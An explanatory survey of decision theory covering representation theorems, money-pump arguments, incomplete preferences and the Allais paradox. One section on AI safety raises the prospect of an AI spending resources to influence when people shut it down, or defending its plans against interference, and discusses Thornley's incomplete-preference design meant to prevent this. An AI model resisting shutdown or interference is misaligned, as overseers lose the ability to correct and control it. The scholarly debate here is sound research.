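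Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that this doesn't answer the question people bring to decision theory, which is what option to take. Requiring their preferences to fit some utility function doesn't settle that, because every option has the highest expected utility on some assignment of probabilities and utilities. The objection is right about a choice considered alone, but overstated for an agent whose other preferences are settled. If the traveller is indifferent between Rome and a 70% chance of Paris, she can't consistently prefer a 60% chance of Paris to Rome. But the axioms leave open which of the two preferences she should give up, and that may be what she wanted to know.

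Meacham and Weisberg also argue against the idea that the theorem reveals a real state of mind. They observe that a cash machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, even though it isn't one. The philosopher Alan Hájek had made a similar point. In Meacham and Weisberg's main example, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger but still prefers the course of action that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem assigns him the same utilities as before, which no longer describe what he wants.

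Meacham and Weisberg reject the objection that such a mind is impossible because wanting something is closely tied to preferring it. They answer that this tie is an additional assumption about psychology, which the theorem can't supply, and that the evidence is against it. Many people would sooner leave the room than brush a cockroach off their desk, though they know it is harmless. In experiments, people reliably violate independence and seem to violate transitivity too. Other psychological theories fit the data better than even the weaker claim that constructed utilities roughly describe people's desires. The utilities might still describe our desires if our preferences obeyed the axioms, but nobody has tested this on an agent whose preferences do.

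The same preferences also fit more than one account of what goes on in the agent's mind. Suppose the strength of the traveller's desire for Rome is 0.343, on a scale from 0 for the village to 1 for Paris, and she takes the cube root of each strength before averaging. She will make the same choices as someone who has a desire of strength 0.7 and averages it directly. In 2000, Lyle Zynda made the parallel point about beliefs. We can also describe an agent who seems to weight utilities by probabilities as having degrees of belief that aren't probabilities, if we change the rule for combining them with utilities to match.

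In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Edward Elliott asks whether such descriptions are different psychological theories or different notations for the same one. If they are only notations, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, there is no real dispute between averages and cube roots. But if they are different theories, the representation theorem gives no reason to choose one over the other, and a realist needs a separate argument for averaging strengths of desire.

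Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, tries to justify averaging utilities. The paper takes probabilities and utilities as given and starts from dominance, the principle that an act with a better result in every state is the better act. Dominance alone leaves most choices open. Taking an umbrella, for example, is better if it rains and worse if it doesn't. To get from dominance to averages, we also have to say how a gain in one state compares with a loss in another. If equal gains and losses of utility cancel out whenever the states are equally likely, then averaging follows in ordinary cases. But someone who gives extra weight to bad results will deny that they cancel. Buchak, who has developed this position in detail, separates how much a person wants each outcome from how they feel about spreading those amounts over different chances.

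Meacham and Weisberg suggest defending the rule as people defend moral principles, by listing its advantages and disadvantages and seeing how well it agrees with considered judgments about cases. This is less ambitious than a proof, but the axioms also need defending, and many of the arguments for them are of this kind. Richard Bradley complains in *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem* that decision theorists have rarely distinguished between measuring beliefs and desires and justifying claims about how rational beliefs and desires behave. The construction with Paris and the village is a good way to measure utilities, because it answers the old worry that they have only an order. But as a justification for averaging, it is no stronger than the axioms. A realist must also show that the quantity it measures is the one the agent has reason to care about.

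### Does every choice maximise something?

The constructivist's reply depended on agents being able to violate the axioms. But if there are no limits on how to describe outcomes, any agent can be counted as consistent. Suppose a person makes every decision by throwing a dart. We can include the exact occasion and the option chosen in the description of each outcome, then assign a utility of 1 to everything the person actually does and 0 to everything else. The dart-thrower then maximises expected utility, and the same method works for anyone else.

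The philosopher John Broome gave a more realistic example, which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets as an exercise. Maurice would choose Rome over a trip to the mountains, because mountains frighten him. He would choose staying at home over Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would choose the mountains over staying at home, because he thinks it cowardly to stay when he could be in the mountains. His preferences seem to form a circle, violating transitivity.

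Maurice can reply that "home" covers two outcomes, because staying home is cowardly when the alternative is the mountains but not when it is Rome. He ranks home without cowardice first, then Rome, the mountains, and home with cowardice, so his preferences are not circular. The reply is reasonable, but if outcomes can always be split this way, transitivity doesn't rule out any preferences.

Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) solves this problem by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may count "home" as two outcomes if it is rational to mind being a coward. But if it is irrational to care whether the minute is odd or even, an agent who reverses a preference between tea and coffee every other minute cannot defend this by distinguishing tea at an odd minute from tea at an even one. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*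 (2022) adopts a similar principle, which treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them.

Maurice's defence has a further complication, because completeness requires him to have a preference between going to the mountains and staying at home when Rome is the only alternative to home. No choice could offer him both options, since if the mountains are available, Rome isn't the only alternative. If he still prefers the mountains, his preferences are circular again, and it seems that no real choice could expose the problem. Gustafsson replies that it isn't rational for Maurice to care about the list of alternatives for its own sake. He may care about cowardice, so the outcome is really "home without being a coward", and he could face a choice between that and the mountains.

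Coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar is a harder case for the principle. Suppose a drinker can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three. If rationality requires indifference between cups that taste the same, then one lump is the same outcome as two, and two the same as three. One lump should then be the same outcome as three, but the drinker can tell those apart. Gustafsson answers that the drinker can tell one lump from two indirectly, because one lump tastes different from three and two lumps don't. This avoids the contradiction, but it also allows the drinker to prefer one of two cups that taste identical, so the principle forbids less than it first appears to.

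An everyday case from Meacham and Weisberg shows how much these limits achieve. Many people would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. If the outcomes are just a $10 saving and a drive, these shoppers are inconsistent. If overpaying for groceries feels worse to them than overpaying for a computer, they can say that the two savings are different outcomes. On Broome's principle, their consistency then depends on whether that feeling is rational, which the axioms don't settle. The principle does restore content to the rule, but only by relying on judgments about what people may reasonably want, and most decision theorists had hoped to avoid judging people's aims.

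The usual definition of an outcome instead lets agents decide for themselves which differences matter. The rule still constrains people, at least when they apply it to their own choices. If Maurice really minds being a coward, he should also mind it when the choice has nothing to do with mountains, and he can't sincerely discover a new concern each time two of his preferences conflict. But an observer who sees only what Maurice does can't tell whether his concerns are sincere. An observer's claim that someone maximises a utility function therefore predicts nothing until the observer also specifies which outcomes count as the same.

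## What goes wrong for an agent whose preferences are cyclic or incomplete?

Many philosophers have tried to justify obeying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms by showing what can happen to someone who violates one. They describe money pumps, in which a series of trades known in advance leaves a person paying for something they could have kept for free.

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example of a money pump in 1955, and Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a version of it. A dean has three contracts for a new professor. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth giving up $500, but prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for rank. Starting with A, the professor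 pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, then $20 to swap C for B, and then $20 to swap B for A. The professor now has the original contract, is $60 poorer, and would pay for the same swaps again.

The example assumes that someone who strictly prefers one thing to another will pay at least a little to get it. Otherwise the professor could escape by refusing to pay for anything.

### Looking ahead

A professor who knows the dean's plans can do better. Suppose the dean will offer the same three swaps, once each, and will charge $20 only for the last. The professor can use backward induction, which means predicting the last choice first and working back. At the third offer, the professor would pay $20 to swap B for A. Accepting B at the second offer therefore means ending up with A and $20 less. The professor prefers C to that, so would refuse the second offer. Accepting C at the first offer means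 keeping C, which the professor prefers to A. The professor takes C, stops there, and pays nothing.

The dean can still profit by asking for the money first. Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz published this version in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020), and Gustafsson now calls it the Upfront Money Pump. The professor starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the series.

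| Offer | If the professor accepts | If the professor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps A and pays $20 | Goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | Swaps A for B | Goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | Swaps A for C | Keeps A |

At offer 3 the professor would take C, which he or she prefers to A. Refusing offer 2 therefore leads to C, and since the professor prefers B to C, he or she would accept B at offer 2. Refusing offer 1 therefore leads to B. The professor prefers A to B even at a cost of $20, and so pays the $20 at offer 1, although refusing all three offers would have kept A for free.

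Because accepting an offer ends the series, the Upfront Money Pump needs a weaker assumption than an older pump did. In the older pump, the dean repeated offers that the professor had turned down, and the prediction worked only if the professor expected to choose sensibly even after a foolish choice, which is a lot to expect. The Upfront Money Pump needs only the assumption that people who have made no mistakes so far will go on trusting themselves to choose sensibly. Suppose the professor could reach offer 3 without a mistake. The professor would then take C there, so refusing B at offer 2 would have been a mistake, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning shows that refusing offer 1 is a mistake.

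If the professor's preferences would stay the same when the price of every contract changed by a penny, the dean can collect more than $1,000,000 from the professor by making a long series of slightly more expensive offers before these three.

The professor arguably did nothing wrong by paying, because keeping A for free was never a realistic prospect. Gustafsson agrees that paying was reasonable given the professor's preferences, but concludes that the preferences are at fault, since they are why the professor couldn't count on refusing C. Gustafsson also assumes that whether someone's preferences are rational cannot depend on which situations they happen to meet, so it doesn't matter that deans rarely behave like this. A person who is never likely to meet a money pump may have no practical reason to change their preferences, but that concerns whether consistent preferences are useful rather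 than whether the person's preferences are rational.

Another worry is that money-pump arguments would also show that people who obey all the axioms are irrational. An exploiter could offer more and more money in an endless series, but require anyone who accepts every offer to give it all back and pay a fee. Each offer would look good even to someone who obeys the axioms. Gustafsson replies that a person who foresaw accepting every later offer would have reason to refuse the first, so rationality can't require accepting them all. Anyone who stops, however, could have had more by stopping later. Gustafsson therefore holds that it is irrational to pay for what one could have kept for free, but not irrational merely to miss a possible gain.

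So far the pump rules out only cycles of strict preference, and transitivity demands more. Suppose the coffee drinker who can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar is indifferent between cups that differ by one lump, but prefers three lumps to one. The Upfront Money Pump doesn't work directly on this person. Gustafsson gets round this with three tickets, each of which pays a cup of coffee when someone draws a coloured ball:

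| Ticket | Red ball | White ball | Blue ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| Y | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |
| Z | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |

X is as good as Y if the ball is red or white, and better if it is blue, so the drinker should prefer X to Y. Likewise, the drinker should prefer Y to Z because Y is better if the ball is white, and Z to X because Z is better if the ball is red. These preferences form a strict cycle over tickets, so the dean's method works again.

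### Sticking to a plan

The professor could avoid all this by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and then doing so, which philosophers call resolute choice. This conflicts with decision-tree separability, an assumption behind the Upfront Money Pump. Separability holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. At offer 3 the professor can have A or C and prefers C, so under this assumption the professor should take C, whatever the plan was.

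*Money-Pump Arguments* examines several accounts of how a resolute professor might turn C down, the simplest being that the professor acts against a preference. Gustafsson objects that this preference already reflects everything the professor cares about. The plan was attractive at the start because it let the professor end up with A without paying for it, but at offer 3 the alternative to following the plan is C.

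Adopting the plan might change what the professor prefers. The dean then gets no money, but only because the professor has given up the cyclic preferences, and the argument was meant to show that such preferences should be given up. Or adopting the plan might make it impossible to accept C later. Gustafsson answers that people who make plans can usually still break them, and that binding oneself to the plan would be an extra option missing from the original problem. The dean could also make that option too expensive to be worth taking.

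A more promising defence is that the professor cares about keeping to plans. Then the choice at offer 3 is between "A, having kept my plan" and "C, having broken it", and the professor may prefer A. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about a past decision for its own sake, because the professor's original reasons for the plan no longer apply. He acknowledges that this judgment about what people may reasonably want goes beyond a purely formal theory. Many people do value sticking to their resolutions. But a professor who claims to value this only when a dean appears would have to show that the claim is sincere, as Maurice had to with his dread of cowardice.

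The online essay *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* argues against separability on the grounds that it treats agents as if they had no memory. That overstates the assumption. Someone who walks out of a dull film may remember what the ticket cost and still think it irrelevant to whether to stay. In the dean's office, ignoring the past seems right because following the plan means giving up something the professor wants more. The case for separability is weaker when the agent has no preference between the options.

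### No preference either way

The philosopher Elliott Thornley imagines a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who prefers neither to the other might be indifferent, as most people are between two piles of ten dollar bills. Or they might have a preferential gap, which violates completeness because they don't find either one at least as good as the other.

A small improvement distinguishes indifference from a gap in preferences. Adding a dollar to one of the piles makes it the better pile, but adding a dollar to the egg probably doesn't make it better than the album. If it doesn't, the owner's preferences have a gap. Forcing the owner to choose doesn't remove the gap, since people can pick without having a preference.

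But the test relies on other axioms. An owner who is indifferent between the album and the egg, and also between the album and the egg plus a dollar, violates transitivity instead of completeness. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out which conditions on preference make such cases evidence of incompleteness. They also argue that the cases need not make rational choice impossible, and that they may be a problem for it only if the preferences are complete.

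A person can have complete preferences without having considered every pair of options. Gustafsson compares such a person to a calculator, which doesn't store every sum but would give an answer if someone entered one. Preferences are still incomplete if someone compares two options and ranks neither at least as high as the other. Many have doubted completeness even when it is understood this way. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) quotes the mathematician Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. Aumann thought that completeness, like some of the other axioms, described real life inaccurately, but that unlike them it was hard to accept even as an ideal.

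### Pumping an agent with gaps

Suppose the owner of the egg can swap it for the album, and can then pay $1 to swap the album back for the egg. The owner has no preference between the egg and the album, or between the album and the egg less $1, so both swaps are allowed. After making them, the owner has the original egg and is $1 poorer.

Gustafsson calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump. Unlike the dean's scheme, it permits the loss without forcing it. The owner could equally well keep the egg, or take the album and stop, so an exploiter who hoped for a dollar might end up having only traded an album for an egg.

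To turn this into a pump that forces the loss, Gustafsson argues for a principle of precaution. Suppose the owner makes both swaps. That sequence is irrational, and Gustafsson holds that an irrational sequence of choices must contain at least one irrational choice, provided the agent's beliefs and preferences are in order. By separability, the second swap isn't irrational, because the owner had no preference between the options that remained. So the first swap must be. But whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later, so the first swap is irrational even if the owner goes on to keep the album.

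The resulting principle tells agents not to go on if going on might lead to something worse than they can have now and can't lead to anything better. An owner who follows it keeps the egg and is safe from the Single-Souring Money Pump. The same caution is costly in the next series, where accepting any offer again ends the matter:

| Offer | If the owner accepts | If the owner refuses |
|---|---|---|
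| 1 | Keeps the egg and pays $1 | Goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | Keeps the egg and pays $2 | Goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | Swaps the egg for the album | Goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | Swaps the egg for the album and pays $1 | Keeps the egg |

At offer 4 the owner has no preference and might choose either option. Refusing offer 3 might therefore lead to the album less $1, which is worse than the album, and can't lead to anything the owner prefers to the album, so a cautious owner would take the album at offer 3. Offer 2 is then a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and again the owner might choose either. Refusing offer 1 might therefore lead to the egg less $2, which is worse than the egg less $1, and can't lead to anything the owner prefers to the egg less $1. The cautious owner therefore accepts offer 1 and pays $1 to keep an egg that was free.

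The reasoning is valid, but the precaution is hard to accept. An owner who is certain they will keep the album after the first swap has no reason to fear making that swap. Gustafsson replies that the argument for precaution assumes nothing about what the agent expects, so it should apply equally to someone who is certain. Critics can answer that this is a flaw in the argument, because what the agent reasonably expects is relevant. They can also reject separability here with little loss, because an owner who has no preference between two options can choose between them based on the past without giving up anything they want more.

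### Never take less than you turned down

For years, writers on AI safety claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent will choose dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. These writers inferred that advanced AI systems will behave like expected utility maximisers, because such systems presumably won't waste what they value.

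By 2023 there were many theorems to cite for this claim, but Thornley argued that none of them proves it.

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage start from axioms and contain nothing about losses. Dutch book arguments concern only beliefs, and the complete class theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments do concern losses, but they aren't theorems, because they rest on assumptions an agent might not satisfy.

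Thornley then proposed a policy under which agents with gaps in their preferences never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. An owner who swaps the egg for the album will then refuse the egg less $1, because the owner has already turned down the egg. In the four-offer series, the owner refuses to pay at offers 1 and 2. If the owner also refuses the album at offer 3, the policy rules out accepting the album less $1 at offer 4. The owner ends up with either the egg or the album and pays nothing.

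The policy never makes the agent act against a preference, as long as the agent knows what offers are coming, uses backward induction and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent turns down A to reach a choice between B and C, and the policy then excludes B because it is worse than A. This would go against a preference only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and an agent who looked ahead would never have turned down A to reach two worse options.

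*Money-Pump Arguments* considers a similar approach, on which agents follow their plans unless they prefer not to. Gustafsson objects that an agent at offer 4 would do nothing irrational by departing from the plan. That may be right, but it doesn't help predict what an agent will do. An agent can follow the policy without being rationally required to, and then the pump fails.

Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity, the standard form of independence, and continuity all assume completeness, so the case for these axioms also weakens without it. The argument against strict cycles doesn't assume completeness, so an agent with incomplete preferences still has reason to avoid cyclic preferences like the professor's.

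Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the writers Thornley was criticising, replied that an agent with no preference between two goods won't object to swapping them, so an exploiter can swap them in whichever direction completes a money pump. This works on an agent that accepts every swap it doesn't mind, but an agent following Thornley's policy would refuse some of them. Yudkowsky also observed that a rock can't choose a dominated strategy, since it has no preferences, and asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that avoids dominated strategies without behaving like a utility maximiser.

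Sami Petersen, who developed Thornley's idea formally, gave an example. Suppose an agent prefers the egg with a dollar to the plain egg, and the album with a dollar to the plain album, but has gaps between any egg and any album. Offered both eggs and the plain album, it sometimes takes the egg with a dollar and sometimes the album. Offered both albums and the egg with a dollar, it sometimes takes the egg with a dollar and sometimes the album with a dollar. If its preferences were complete, the first pattern would mean it was indifferent between the egg with a dollar and the plain album. It would then always take the album with a dollar in the second case, but it sometimes takes the egg.

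Cyclic or incomplete preferences can be hard to detect in practice. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro, 2025) shows that without completeness, testing whether a person's choices fit some preference is computationally hard when the observer can't choose which menus to watch. The test may even require infinitely many observations.

### Do the gaps last?

An agent can avoid losses and still miss gains. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell imagine two people who share a pizza and accept a swap only if both prefer the new topping. Suppose both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. To simplify the example, suppose they start with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. They are offered anchovy when they have mushroom, and pepperoni when they have anchovy. One of them vetoes each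 swap, so they keep the topping they started with. If they had agreed to accept either swap when offered, they would have had anchovy just as often and pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time, which both would prefer.

If they agree in advance to accept both swaps, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. The chance of anchovy is unchanged, and pepperoni has replaced mushroom, which is an improvement for both of them. But they now act as if they ranked pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, which is a complete ranking. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete those preferences.

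Thornley replied that the veto is only one way of handling gaps in preferences, and a shortsighted one. An agent that foresees being able to trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni can make the first trade in order to get pepperoni, without coming to prefer anchovy to mushroom in general. Wentworth answered that real agents rarely know which trades are coming. Thornley responded that they can treat an uncertain series of trades as a lottery and choose among lotteries in the same way.

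Thornley also showed that committing in advance doesn't always help. Suppose an agent must choose between A and B, which it can't compare. There is an even chance that choosing B will lead to an improved A; otherwise, choosing A will lead to an improved B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, the chance that it misses an improvement is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is. The pizza example works because its offers are lopsided. Such offers are common enough, though, and Thornley conceded that an agent with gaps in its preferences may have no reason to resist having those gaps filled, since the new preferences wouldn't lead it to do anything it now disprefers.

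In Petersen's formal version, the agent considers all the plans still open to it and discards any that is worse than another. It also discards any that was worse, at an earlier point, than a plan that remains. Petersen proved that such an agent never carries out a plan that was worse than another available plan, even when chance events intervene. Petersen also asked how far the rule makes an agent act as if its preferences were complete. An agent that gave up the egg for the album and then gets an unexpected offer of the egg less $1 must refuse, just as if it preferred the album. But if the agent can compare outcomes only within certain groups, and not between them, the best outcomes of different groups remain open to it however many choices it faces.

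Wentworth objected that once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as if its preferences were complete and may defend the plan against interference. This matters because Thornley wants to design AI systems that have no preference about when people shut them down and so won't spend resources to influence it. Petersen answered that the rule is only one part of such a design, and that an agent offered the same choice afresh might choose differently. Both the objection and the reply seem right. Within a single plan the agent can be hard to tell from a utility maximiser, and the difference appears only across separate decisions. Thornley's argument still refutes the claim that a theorem rules out competent agents with gaps in their preferences. Whether training or experience would leave those gaps in place is an empirical question.

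### Gaps and gambles

Incomplete preferences cause a different problem when lotteries are involved. In an example from Lederman, a consumer would like to have one more apple and one more orange, but has no preference between keeping what they have and gaining four apples while losing two oranges, or between keeping what they have and gaining four oranges while losing two apples. Suppose a fair coin toss decides which of the two trades they get. On average, the toss adds one apple and one orange, so the consumer seems to have good reason to want it. But however the coin lands, they get a trade they didn't prefer to keeping what they had.

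The usual way to model gaps in an agent's preferences is to give the agent several utility functions and say that it prefers one lottery to another only when every function gives the first a higher expected utility. This keeps the independence axiom. Suppose one function gives each apple 0.8 and each orange 0.2, and another reverses the weights. The four-apple trade is worth 2.8 on the first function and −0.8 on the second, and the four-orange trade has the reverse values, so the consumer can't rank either trade against doing nothing. The coin toss is worth 1 on both functions, so the consumer must prefer it to doing nothing.

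Lederman finds this hard to believe, and proposes Negative Dominance, the principle that nobody should prefer one lottery to another unless some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. Every plausible theory with complete preferences satisfies this. Lederman proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with independence if the range of gaps is rich enough, and constructs a consistent theory that keeps the gaps and gives up independence. One could equally respond to the conflict by giving up the gaps. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) take a similar approach to many kinds of moral and personal value in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*. They combine Negative Dominance with the principle that a lottery is better if it improves some people's prospects and leaves everyone else's equally good.

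A related problem arises if someone tosses a coin to decide which of the egg and the album goes in the left box and which in the right, then adds a dollar to the left box. Each treasure is equally likely to be in either box, so the left box seems clearly better because of the extra dollar. Yet whichever way the coin landed, the owner has no preference between the contents of the two boxes. Francis and Gustafsson argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that the owner should take the left box. This seems the better answer, because the dollar is an advantage on any view of the two treasures and the owner doesn't know which box holds which. But it means that agents with gaps in their preferences can't always judge a gamble by asking whether they will prefer what they get.

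### Keeping what one has

People with incomplete preferences may already have ways of dealing with the gaps. *The Rationality of Choice* (Mandler, 2025) argues that agents can violate completeness or transitivity without making themselves worse off, by keeping what they have unless someone offers a clear improvement. This policy resembles the pizza-sharers' veto, so it protects agents from losses but can make them miss gains reachable only by an indirect route.

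*Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) uses the same idea to explain several patterns that psychologists have treated as errors, including the endowment effect, in which people demand more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it. Suppose someone has no preference between a mug and any sum from $3 to $7. If they make only trades that are clear improvements, they will buy a mug only for less than $3 and sell one only for more than $7. The usual explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The article instead distinguishes evaluating the options from carrying out a choice, and attributes the caution to the second step. Both accounts predict the gap between the two prices, so we can't tell from the gap alone which is right.

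The article gives a similar explanation of the sunk cost effect, in which people stay with a project because of what they have already put into it. Thornley's policy resembles this effect. The owner refuses the egg less $1 because of an egg that is no longer available, which Gustafsson would call a sunk cost. Letting the past override a preference between the remaining options would be a mistake, but an owner with a gap between them uses the past only to settle what their preferences leave open, and this saves them a dollar.

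### A price for the last sliver of risk

Gustafsson also offers a money pump for independence, but has only something close to one for continuity. Suppose someone prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any chance of death, however small, to get the second bar. They have a ticket that almost certainly gives two bars and otherwise brings death. They would rather have one bar for certain than the ticket. If a penny is a small enough price, they would also rather have two bars less a penny than one bar. So they will pay a penny to exchange the ticket for two bars for certain.

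They will pay the same penny whether the chance of death is one in a thousand or one in a trillion. An exploiter can therefore collect a fixed sum for removing an arbitrarily small chance of death, but the chance can't be zero, because then the person would already have the two bars and wouldn't pay. Continuity also rules out the opposite attitude, which is being willing to pay a fixed sum for any chance, however small, of some wonderful prize.

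Gustafsson needs a new principle to condemn these preferences, that it is irrational to pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in one's chances. Gustafsson allows that this may be less plausible than the ban on paying for what one could keep for free. Someone might object that the prize is infinitely better than the alternative. Gustafsson replies that they should then pay any finite price for the slightest increase in their chance of winning it, which seems extreme. But the buyer in the candy example gets a slightly smaller chance of dying for the penny, and says that this is worth more to them than the money. The argument will convince someone who thinks a one-in-a-trillion chance isn't worth a penny, but they would have accepted continuity in this case anyway.

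## May a rational agent care about risk itself?

The independence axiom forbids an agent to care how the good and bad results of a gamble combine, and this rules out one common kind of caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example of two coffee drinkers to show that people can have two different reasons for avoiding a gamble. One can't tolerate more than one cup a day, and the other enjoys a second cup as much as the first. Both would rather have one cup for certain than toss a coin for two cups or none. The one-cup drinker has nothing to gain from the toss, while the other stands to gain as much as to lose but wants to be sure of getting some coffee.

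Expected utility theory represents both drinkers the same way. People are risk averse about coffee or money if they prefer a sure amount to any gamble with the same average. Someone who maximises expected utility has this preference only if their utility curve is concave, which means each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. In the theory, the second cup therefore adds less utility than the first, even for the drinker who enjoys both cups equally. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes this as strange. Someone who loves the thrill of a gamble could still value each extra pound less than the last, and the textbook adds that someone else might value every penny equally and still avoid risk.

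A constructivist can reply that utilities are only numbers that fit an agent's preferences, so they don't have to match any separate fact about enjoyment. But this reply works only if some utility curve fits all of the agent's preferences.

### Small bets and large ones

The economist Matthew Rabin showed how much a utility curve has to bend to explain ordinary caution. He proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) that if someone with a concave utility curve would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum.

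We can see why by dividing the person's possible wealth into blocks of $110. Refusing the bet means the next $110 would add no more utility than the last $100 did. On a concave curve, the top $100 of a block carries at most 10/11 of the block's utility, so each block adds at most 10/11 as much as the one below it. If the block just below the person's present wealth has a utility of 1, the blocks above it add at most 10/11, then (10/11)², and so on, which totals less than 10 however many blocks there are. The blocks below present wealth have utilities of at least 1, 1.1, 1.21 and so on, and the first nine, which come to $990, total more than 13.5. Losing $1,000 would therefore remove more utility than any gain could add.

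Few people can say what bets they would refuse at every level of wealth, but a much weaker assumption leads to nearly the same result. Suppose someone would refuse the small bet at any wealth from $1,000 below their present level to $10,000 above it. By the same arithmetic, they would accept an even chance of losing $1,000 only if the prize for winning were more than $2 million.

Defenders of the rule can accept all this and advise people to take the small bet. That is good advice for anyone who can easily afford to lose $100. Someone who routinely refuses such bets therefore needs a reason other than the declining value of money.

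### Allais's two choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that no utility curve can fit, if outcomes are just sums of money. Allais used francs, but most later versions use dollars. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the lotteries pay as follows:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
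| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B, because A makes them a millionaire for certain. They also choose D over C, because a 10% chance is almost as good as an 11% chance and the prize is five times as large. Writing the utilities of the prizes as U(0), U(1) and U(5), and cancelling what the two sides share, the choices imply:

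A over B: 0.11 × U(1) > 0.10 × U(5) + 0.01 × U(0)

D over C: 0.10 × U(5) + 0.01 × U(0) > 0.11 × U(1)

These contradict each other, whatever the three utilities are.

Savage gave the common answers when he first met a version of these choices, but then he laid the lotteries out by ticket, as in the table above. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they give no reason to choose either way. On the first eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B to D. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D. Savage called this the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same results outside some event, the choice between them should depend only on their results within it. He changed his mind about C and D and wrote, "I have corrected an error" (quoted in Nielsen and Rehbeck 2022, *When Choices Are Mistakes*).

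The sure-thing principle restates the independence axiom for acts and states. Allais objected that people can reasonably care about the whole spread of results. People who choose A want certainty, which A offers only because tickets 12 to 100 also pay a million.

### Counting regret

A less drastic way to defend the common answers is to describe the outcomes more fully. Someone who chooses B and draws ticket 1 gets nothing and knows they turned down a certain million. If the outcome includes their regret, "nothing" under B is worse than "nothing" under D, and the contradiction disappears.

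Redescribing outcomes is sometimes clearly right. In an example by the economist Mark Machina, a mother with one treat and two children would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright. If the outcomes are described only as "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it", the toss can't have a higher expected utility than both alternatives. But the mother cares about fairness, so "Ben gets it after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ben gets it because I chose him".

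Regret is a less convincing explanation of the Allais choices, partly because it may have to be enormous. Suppose nothing, one million and five million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Without regret, B has an expected utility of 1.09 and A has 1. B pays nothing only on ticket 1, which has a one in a hundred chance of being drawn, so B falls below A only if getting nothing and regretting it has a utility below −9. That is more than nine times as bad as a million dollars is good. The regret can be milder if the utility curve is flatter. If five million has a utility of only 1.2, for example, getting nothing with regret only needs a utility below −1.

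Another problem is that the regret has to be specifically about giving up a certainty. Someone who chooses D and draws ticket 1 can see from the table that C would have paid a million, just as A would have. If they regret missing what the same ticket could have paid, they should regret it equally in both cases.

Redescribing outcomes can also require the agent to have preferences about impossible options, as it did for Maurice and his trips. If A's outcome is "a million, with the comfort of knowing it was certain", the axioms require the agent to rank lotteries that give this outcome half the time, but the agent can have that comfort only if there is no lottery.

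### Weighting the good results

Buchak defends the common answers without changing the outcomes. In addition to probabilities and utilities, her theory gives each agent a risk function, r, which says how much weight the agent gives to improvements that happen only with a certain probability. To evaluate a lottery, list its outcomes from worst to best as x₁ to xₙ, and let qᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something later in the list. The lottery's risk-weighted expected utility is

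REU = U(x₁) + r(q₂) × [U(x₂) − U(x₁)] + … + r(qₙ) × [U(xₙ) − U(xₙ₋₁)]

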